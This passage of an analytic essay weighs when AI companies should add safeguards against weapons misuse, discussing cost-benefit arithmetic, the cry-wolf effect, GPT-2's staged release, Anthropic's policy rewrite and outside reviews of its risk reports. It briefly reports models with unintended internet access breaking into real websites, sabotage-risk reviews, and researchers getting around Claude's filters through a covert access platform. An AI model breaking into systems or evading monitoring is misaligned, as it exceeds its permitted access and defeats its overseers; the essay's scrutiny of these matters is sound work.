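- those outcomes are realistic.

A cheap, narrow filter on a model like Opus 4 comes close to meeting these conditions. A long delay probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a company and its users care a great deal about what they would lose by waiting.

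Steel objects that the decision is easy when all four conditions hold. Many other rules would recommend the same precaution in those cases, so the cases offer little guidance on what to do when one of the conditions fails. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

Maximin also has trouble with safeguards that might not work. Suppose the $20 million filter could turn out to be useless against a real attacker. The worst outcome is then a loss of $100 billion plus $20 million with the filter and $100 billion without it, so under a literal reading of maximin, the company should skip the filter. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how far each option could fall short of the best available choice. Without the filter, the company could fall short by almost $100 billion,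 if the filter would have worked. With it, the shortfall is at most $20 million, so the company should add the filter. Advocates of precaution have defended both rules, but the two conflict here over a very cheap safeguard. Gardiner's second condition offers a way out, because it assumes that the cautious option guarantees a minimum, and a filter that might fail doesn't.

Steel keeps the principle general but requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also give grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. To choose a version of the principle, Steel proposes setting a safety target and then adopting the least demanding standard of evidence that still meets the consistency test.

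A rule against any step that could possibly lead to mass deaths fails the consistency test. It forbids releasing Opus 4 without a filter, but it also forbids the filter, because the blocked research could possibly have stopped a pandemic. A narrower rule forbids a step only when tests and experts point to a specific way it could lead to mass deaths. The planning trials and expert reports on Opus 4 arguably meet that standard. Nobody has comparable evidence that a narrow filter, with exemptions for vetted researchers, would cause mass deaths, so this rule supports the filter without also forbidding it.

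The limits on Astra are a harder case, because there is evidence of harm both with and without them. Giving vetted defenders access reduces the harm the limits cause, which makes them easier to justify.

Almost everyone in this debate also requires the harm to be at least minimally plausible. This is Gardiner's fourth condition, and Sunstein grants that even the strong version needs it to avoid absurdity. Steel points out that this minimum is not enough, because the precaution may plausibly cause harm too. Under his consistency test, the company must also consider what harm the safeguard might do, which is part of *C* in the formula. The test doesn't require a numerical probability.

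### Where the argument is weakest

The formula's result is only as reliable as its inputs, and *p* and *L* are guesses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined, so nobody can list the events that an estimate of *L* should cover. The table shows how the two limits change with the invented numbers.

| Assumption | A $20 million filter is worth it if *p* is above | A $5 billion delay is worth it if *p* is above |
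|---|---|---|
| *L* = $100 billion, *e* = 50% | 0.04% | 10% |
| *L* ten times smaller | 0.4% | Never worth it |
| *e* ten times smaller | 0.4% | Never worth it |
| Both ten times smaller | 4% | Never worth it |
| The company counts only 1% of *L* | 4% | Never worth it |

The filter is justified even if the estimates are far off. It is still worth adding in every row if *p* is 5%, but the delay is no longer justified if *L* or *e* is ten times too high. Companies can therefore defend cheap safeguards without good estimates, but anyone who demands a long halt because a danger cannot be ruled out needs much better estimates.

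Attitudes to risk matter in the same cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons people may give worst cases special attention: they can't assign precise probabilities, or they give bad outcomes extra weight. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 1% and 15%. The filter is worth adding anywhere in that range, but a pessimist who assumes 15% would choose the delay, while someone who assumes the midpoint, 8%, would not.

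### Substitutes and the company's own incentives

Safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model or from one whose weights are already public. How much less depends on the attacker. In Commey's model, which uses illustrative figures rather than measurements, well-resourced adversaries find an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders after about 1.43 years, so withholding it could delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. About 61% of well-resourced adversaries would have a substitute within a year, but most opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, would not. The case for safeguards against amateurs, like ASL-3's filters for known weapons, is therefore stronger than the case for trying to keep a capability from a state.

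Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to publishing the weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 18.3% of them, compared with 7.7% when the assumptions varied over a narrower range and 32.3% when they varied over a wider one. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend greatly on the range of assumptions the analyst starts with.

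The argument from substitutes is also risky if every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models. Each can truthfully claim that its filter would prevent very little, because attackers would switch to one of the other four. If all five reason this way, nobody adds a filter, though filters on all five might have prevented half the loss. A low *e* for one company can therefore be a reason for common rules. OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift against a fixed year for some thresholds, which prevents companies from using each other's models as a reason not to add safeguards. But this method also counts help that attackers could now get elsewhere, which can make a safeguard look more useful than it is.

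A company would also bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Commey allows for this by multiplying the harm by the share the company takes into account. If that share is 1%, as in the last row of the table, the company would add the filter only when *p* is above 4%, and would never choose the delay. Some of a safeguard's costs also fall on others, so a company that considers only its own interests will prefer a safeguard that blocks biologists' work to one that uses its own computing power or postpones its revenue. Its estimate of *C* may also include the credibility it would lose through a false alarm, which is especially hard to estimate.

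### When a bare possibility seems to justify anything

If *L* is large enough, even a tiny *p* will justify almost any precaution. Suppose someone values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, so that human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, a delay that halved this chance would be worth $40 billion, eight times its cost. No test could exclude a one-in-a-million chance, so by this reasoning the company should delay every model forever.

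But somebody could just as easily imagine a one-in-a-million chance that the delayed model would have prevented extinction. Without evidence favouring one possibility over the other, whoever does the calculation can get either answer by choosing which possibility to count. A company should therefore have some specific evidence about the model before it uses the formula. Anthropic had such evidence for Opus 4, but the words "cannot rule out" don't by themselves show that a company has any.

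### Saying what harm to expect

The same arithmetic applies when a company decides to go ahead without safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all plausibly above their companies' thresholds for help with weapons, although none had the safeguards required at those thresholds. He put the chance that o3 was above the threshold at perhaps 35% with good elicitation, but stressed that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields. He wanted companies to state their uncertainty, ideally in numbers. He also wanted any company that believed the benefits of going ahead outweighed the expected deaths to say how many deaths it expected and why it still thought the release was right.

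Such a statement might use Greenblatt's 35% and assume that a model with the capability raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a pandemic would kill 10 million people. (The last two numbers are again invented.) The expected toll is then 3,500 deaths a year. In nearly every year the model would cause no deaths, so a year without a disaster would not show that a company's estimate was right.

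A company's lawyers would probably never approve such a sentence. Announcing that a model may help with weapons could also attract people who want to use it for that. The company could instead give its estimate to an independent body and let that body decide what to publish, which would at least reduce the risk of attracting those people.

The estimate would also be very rough, but a company that releases a model without a safeguard has already made a judgment about these numbers. If it is weighing everyone's losses, it must believe that *peL* is smaller than *C*. For a $20 million filter that would prevent half the loss, it must believe the expected loss is less than $40 million, or fewer than four deaths at $10 million a life.

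## Whether repeated warnings lose their force

If a company takes precautions whenever a model has a small probability of being dangerous, most of the models it takes them for will be harmless. Each decision can be right, but the repeated warnings may still do damage over the years if governments, customers and other companies stop taking them seriously. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours ignored him when a real wolf came.

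### How often a cautious rule is wrong

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of new models have crossed a capability threshold, and that a company's rule flags 95% of those and half of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the rule flags 95 of the 100 that have crossed the threshold and 450 of the 900 that have not. About 83% of the 545 flagged models are therefore false alarms.

The rule is still useful, mainly because the models it doesn't flag are rarely dangerous. Only five of those 455 models, or about 1%, have crossed the threshold. But a flag by itself raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 17%.

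The share of correct alarms depends on how common dangerous models are and how cautious the rule is:

| Models over the threshold | Very cautious rule: flags 99% of dangerous models and 80% of others | Rule in the example: 95% and 50% | Lenient rule: 80% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% of alarms correct | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 47% |
| 30% | 35% | 45% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 66% | 89% |

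A company can make its warnings more accurate by requiring more evidence before issuing them, but it will then miss more dangerous models. If 10% of models are over the threshold, the lenient rule misses 20 dangerous models in every 1,000 tested, and the very cautious rule misses one. Only better tests can reduce both false alarms and missed models at the same time.

People who take a designation to mean "this model is dangerous" expect nearly every alarm to be correct. If they later learned that five in six were false, they would feel misled, even though the rule had worked as designed. News coverage encourages this misunderstanding. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) states as fact, in the headline and again near the top, that the model can help people make biological weapons. Further down, it quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that the company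 "can't say for sure". OpenAI also blurred the difference between a known danger and one that can't be ruled out, since Barak called the risk "very real" and the company labelled the model "High capability".

### What research on false alarms has found

Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, close to the 83% in the example.

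The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in early laboratory experiments, published as *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which he warned participants that an electric shock was coming. In one experiment, three successive warnings gave them three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour, since people can become less afraid of a warning and still take the precaution. Behaviour matters more for AI, where an official tired of hearing about dangerous models may still require safeguards.

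Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused a false alarm. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note that cites the book, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. But Mackie adds that warnings have become less effective over time for hazards with a high rate of false alarms.

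In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, there were 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. This is indirect evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings, because casualty records don't show who ignored a warning.

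American forecasters have since given fewer false alarms, but they have also missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The article attributes this to a higher threshold for warning, not to a change in skill. The forecasters have in effect moved towards the lenient rule in the table. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit despite these risks.

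A controlled experiment can show more directly whether false alarms cause people to ignore advice. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. An AI company can use the same calculation to decide when a safeguard is worth adding.

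A computer program advised the students, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. The most cautious version recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights, and 38 of those were false alarms. The least cautious version recommended it on 15 nights, with eight false alarms, but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students made worse decisions with either extreme, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the cry-wolf effect in this 354-participant experiment as significant but moderate.

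Giving students the probability of frost along with the advice improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study using a similar game, found that recommendations without a probability are more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they convey false certainty. A follow-up tested whether explaining how the risk led to the recommendation could replace the probability, and found little evidence that it could.

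### Two surveys that disagree

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, as calculated from the published regression.

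The respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated them at 1 or 2 for frequency on a ten-point scale, although the true false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their beliefs about the ratio did not predict what they did.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 adults online in twelve southeastern US states. They found that neither the local false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. Respondents mainly reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm.

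Neither survey is conclusive. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific, recent event, which makes their record of behaviour more reliable. But only 11% of the households they tried took part, and the 804 respondents came from 17 counties, which gave only 17 local ratios to compare. The result is therefore much less certain than the number of interviews suggests. Lim and colleagues covered far more counties but relied on older memories, and what people say they would do after a false alarm is weak evidence of what they will do.

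Given the casualty data and the experiment as well, frequent false alarms probably make people respond somewhat less to warnings. But the effect is smaller than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, since many people still take shelter even though three in four warnings are false alarms.

### What carries over to AI

People under a tornado warning usually find out within hours whether the tornado came, but the public never learns whether most warnings about AI models were correct. People can see whether a disaster happens but not whether a model has a dangerous capability, and a disaster is unlikely even when the warning is correct.

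Suppose a model with the capability has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack. Then 99 in 100 correct warnings would be followed by a first year without an attack. If a flagged model had a 17.4% chance of being dangerous, a year without an attack should lower that only to 17.3%. Anyone who counts each such year as a false alarm will lose confidence in warnings that may have been right. Mackie recommends that the company explain its mistake, but it can't restore confidence that way when nobody has established that the warning was mistaken.

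Repeated AI warnings are also less independent than they look. After Anthropic failed to rule out that Opus 4 could help people make known weapons, it treated stronger models as having the same capability by default. The warnings therefore mostly reflect the single question of whether Opus 4 had that capability, and Anthropic never answered it publicly. If Opus 4 lacked the capability, that would be one false alarm, and it would be little evidence about the later models, which were more capable.

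Past false alarms are also a poor guide because AI models improve every few months, whereas the share of tornado warnings that turn out to be false changes slowly. As models improve, more of them cross the threshold, which corresponds to moving down the rows of the table. A company using the example rule would be right in 4% of its alarms when 2% of models are over the threshold, but in 66% when half of them are. Listeners who judge today's warning by the early record will therefore trust it too little.

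Designations also have a different audience from tornado warnings. Households respond to a tornado warning by spending a short time in a basement. The general public doesn't have to do anything in response to a designation, which mostly affects the company that makes it and that company's users. The people whose response matters are regulators, biosecurity specialists and rival companies. They have more time than a family in a storm and can weigh a probability, so past false alarms won't necessarily affect them in the same way. They also have more reason to ask what the company gains from the warning.

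### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

The best-known case of an AI company accused of crying wolf predates safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two graduate students had published their own replication.

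Some researchers welcomed the attempt to think about misuse before publication, but others objected strongly. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. The press described the model as "too dangerous to release", and when nothing dramatic followed, people remembered the warning as a false alarm.

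That judgement is partly unfair. OpenAI had expressed a concern without claiming to have confirmed it, and because publishing weights is irreversible, the nine-month delay let it watch for misuse while it could still withhold them. But OpenAI never specified what the model would have to be able to do to justify the concern, so no test could settle whether the warning was prudent, as OpenAI could claim, or a false alarm, as critics could.

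The tornado surveys suggest why such episodes leave resentment. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that wasn't borne out. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. Critics of GPT-2's staged release saw it as a warning without good cause, and many people now see warnings from AI companies as marketing.

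The suspicion is understandable, because a model that might help someone make a biological weapon must also be good at biology, which makes it a more attractive product. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on attempts to misuse its models, including for research that could support biological weapons. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

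A warning can be true even if the company benefits from giving it. The motive still matters because outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and they learn nothing from a warning that the company would have given whether or not it had found a danger. "We cannot rule it out" is especially open to this suspicion, because even if the model proved harmless, the company might still have been unable to rule out the danger at the time.

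Warnings are more believable when the company issuing them gives something up. Anthropic's broad filters on Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch, which would be an odd way to treat paying customers if the company only wanted to advertise the model's biology. OpenAI paused some of its own projects over Astra and then confirmed the danger. Marketing alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for either decision. It could still have been one motive among several, particularly since biologists and defenders bore much of the burden, while the companies gained a reputation for responsibility.

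OpenAI did gain such a reputation from ChatGPT Agent, at least among some specialists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published a favourable assessment by Teran, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommended the approach to other developers. Teran was praising the decision to act under uncertainty, so the praise would stand even if the model turned out to be harmless. But Teran questioned how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed access, and how quickly it could catch someone misusing the model.

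### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Warnings can also fail because they were never convincing enough. Anthropic reported this problem in February 2026 when it explained why it was rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. When one of its models crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act as well. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't help much, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and concluded that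 its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the requirements Anthropic expected at higher levels of capability. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

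Anthropic instead split the policy in two. One part sets out what the company plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals on which it promises to grade itself, and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

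This account of why a precautionary designation persuades few people outside the company is honest, but it probably blames ambiguity too much. Within months of the first designation, OpenAI had adopted similar protections for ChatGPT Agent on equally uncertain evidence, and Anthropic notes that other companies have added filters for bioweapons. Uncertain evidence was apparently enough for companies to adopt inexpensive safeguards. It was not enough to produce new laws or very expensive security, but it takes a higher probability of danger to justify those, so a reasonable government might have held back even if it took the warning seriously.

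Ambiguity was also a convenient explanation for a company that wanted fewer binding commitments, though outsiders can't tell how much that motive influenced the change. The change makes later warnings somewhat harder to interpret, because a company has more reason to be sure that a threshold has been crossed if announcing it commits the company to burdensome measures.

Politicians are still responding to the warnings. After Anthropic's misuse report in September, Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complaining that the country was counting on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction. Casar was already campaigning for a ban on "superintelligent" AI, so his complaint is not evidence that the report persuaded anyone new.

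### Were the biology alarms of 2025 false?

Some coverage of the misuse report gives the impression that Anthropic has since admitted its first alarm was false. Volz wrote in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company's evaluations had shown its older models could not yet meaningfully assist in dangerous biological research. If that were the whole statement, the designation of Claude Opus 4 would have been a false alarm.

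The original statement is narrower. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of models that were "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user". The missing words, "a sophisticated user", change the meaning because Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for what it might do for people with only basic technical training. A model that is useless to an expert can still help a beginner.

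Anthropic confirms this reading in its next sentence, where it explains that the safeguards on those models were mostly meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. The statement is therefore consistent with the company's May 2025 decision ruling out the need for ASL-4, and it leaves the question about novices open. The Associated Press included the qualification when it quoted the sentence.

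For its newer models, Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about sophisticated users. It added the broad filters to Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution". The company is therefore uncertain about experts, as it was about novices in 2025.

The report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development:

- **Chikungunya virus.** A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's developers later routed such requests to more permissive models.
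- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 about how the virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models had blocked this work. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical.
- **Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox.** Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research was about weakening a virus.
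- **Venoms and toxins.** In two separate cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxic molecules, largely for stated medical purposes. The filters let most of this through by design, since their purpose was to stop novices from making known weapons.

These cases show that skilled researchers want Claude's help badly enough to get around its restrictions and that recent models can save them time, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went further than the evidence when he told the Times that these were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

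The cases also help little in judging the alarms of 2025, because all five involve trained scientists. Novices may be absent because few of them try, because filters stop them early, or because Anthropic left them out when it chose the most notable cases it had found. The bird flu case mildly supports a different decision, Anthropic's clearance of Sonnet 4 in May 2025. A capable researcher later relied on that model for work of real concern, and it apparently provided little beyond clerical help, although this rests on Anthropic's own estimate.

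The lack of clearly concerning misuse among the contractors with unfiltered access doesn't settle the question either, because people who never try to build a weapon can't show whether a model would have helped them. The laboratory trial with novices tested this directly but was too small to give an answer.

It is therefore still unknown whether Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent had the capability. OpenAI's confirmation that Astra had reached the Critical level shows that a precautionary warning can be right, but it concerned hacking and provides almost no evidence about biology.

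### False alarms and reasonable bets

A decision to issue a warning is bad only if the evidence at the time did not justify it, but people who complain about crying wolf usually treat every false alarm as a bad decision.

From outside the company, a false alarm about Opus 4 looks the same as a correct alarm about a danger that never materialised. If Opus 4 never had the capability, its designation was a false alarm, but still a reasonable bet, because the model had clearly improved on dangerous tasks, outside experts were worried, and the narrow filters were a fairly small burden. If Opus 4 did have the capability but no terrorist ever tried to use it, the alarm was correct.

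A false alarm deserves criticism if the company had little evidence to begin with, chose a precaution too burdensome for the probability of harm, or kept it in place after learning that the model was harmless. The burden of OpenAI's precaution with GPT-2 was fairly small, since the delay was short and the company released the model in stages. Its evidence is easier to criticize, because OpenAI had not defined the danger it was looking for.

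The boy in the fable knew there was no wolf, so his alarms were not reasonable bets. Outsiders would need a record of many alarms and their outcomes to tell a company like him from a careful one. If a company gave each of twenty unrelated models a 17% chance of being dangerous, three or four of them should turn out to be. If none did, either the company was too quick to raise the alarm or it was unlucky, which would happen only about 2% of the time. Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI company, because companies publish no such probabilities and have publicly resolved almost none of their alarms.

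## How outsiders can check or contest a designation

Without a record of past alarms, outsiders have to judge designations one at a time, and how much they can establish depends on their access. Anyone can read a system card, but only a few organisations have seen the unpublished evidence behind one or tested a model without its safeguards. Most of these checks are also better at showing that a company was too lenient than that it was too strict.

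### Reading what the company has published

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. They agreed with the company that this was unlikely but objected to how it had reached that conclusion.

The verdict depended mostly on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three is too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if all three thought the model fell short, as many as 63% of comparable experts could disagree, by the same calculation used when every participant in a small trial fails.

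The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on predicting and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people who took the test had two to ten times the model's resources. The people could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens cost $50 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic pays scientists in this field roughly $150 to $250 an hour.

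The test should show whether the score rises when the model gets more computing power, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish that. Equal spending isn't really the right standard, because an attacker could buy more tokens. The reviewers' objection would fail if the score levelled off, but if it kept rising, the test would be weak evidence for ruling anything out, particularly since Mythos 5 had already matched the best of 57 people on this task.

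Their most serious complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked the verdict. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. It disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons, even though its evidence there was more subjective and it had become less confident in its conclusion.

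The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's verdict followed from the published evidence, but they had to assume that Anthropic had reported the evidence correctly. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the verdict than it may seem.

Public documents are more useful for comparing companies. In the summer of 2025, a critic compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had published about their safeguards for biology. Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters worked, though not a complete argument that their models were safe. Google DeepMind's report did not mention that it used filters to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had filters against chemical weapons, a claim anyone with an account could check. Its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, though the critic allowed that xAI might have made its filters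 narrow on purpose.

Outsiders can't easily check a company's security, but a change in its rules can give them evidence about it. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its security had to withstand. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's change log, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A critic presumed that Anthropic could not have met the old standard. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

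Readers can also compare a company's claims with its record. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had run a test in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic conceded several objections in the report without changing its conclusions, and that many of the report's other claims were hard for outsiders to evaluate.

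GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. For example, Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors for eleven months. Readers could not have discovered this gap from earlier documents, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

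### Reading the company's files

A reviewer with access to unpublished material can find errors that careful readers of the public version would miss. METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy.

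METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, is the most informative outside review for judging designations. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other sensitive fields, and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR received the questions asked in an internal survey, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal critique of the report, and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research at the company.

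Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. Sixteen staff members took part, and the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so anyone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all sixteen had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the probability was very low.

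Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer, so the result was not unanimous at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly. However, Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, so this check could not catch anyone who had misread the question and wrongly chosen "Unlikely".

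One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

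Anthropic had already disclosed in the system card that five people initially answered differently, so public readers could have criticised the follow-up, but they could not have known about the missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and prepared a second version of its review without this objection.

One missing answer hardly changes the overall result, but the survey had other problems. Its title referred to ASL-4, and staff read in the introduction that the company would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could encourage people to understate what the model could do. Its earlier research on software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

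METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, that would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR rated each step of the argument separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
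|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the overall conclusion mainly for reasons not in the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. Anthropic's verdict seems to have been right, but Anthropic had not shown this at the time of publication.

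Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a new model. They are also weaker evidence about weapons risks than about automated research, because someone planning an attack would try to keep it secret, while a research field that AI had automated would be hard to hide.

The review was slow by industry standards. METR began on 6 March and delivered both versions 52 days later, on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

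Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions and did not use the veto, but a reviewer might soften a criticism to avoid a veto. A veto also makes favourable reviews less convincing, since the public sees only those the company allows. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

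### Who can review the weapons verdicts

METR did not assess the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and says it lacks the expertise. SecureBio, which has that expertise, wrote a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cited SecureBio's report as a description of what a reviewer would need, which is all the unpublished data behind the verdict and answers to follow-up questions. They argued that an outside assessor who had these could draw public conclusions about the risk without publishing anything dangerous.

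However, SecureBio helped develop several of the tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation. These included the long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and the test of evading DNA suppliers' checks. If SecureBio reviewed a verdict based on those tests, it would partly be reviewing its own work. This is a bigger problem for judging whether the tests measure the right thing than for checking whether Anthropic reported the scores correctly.

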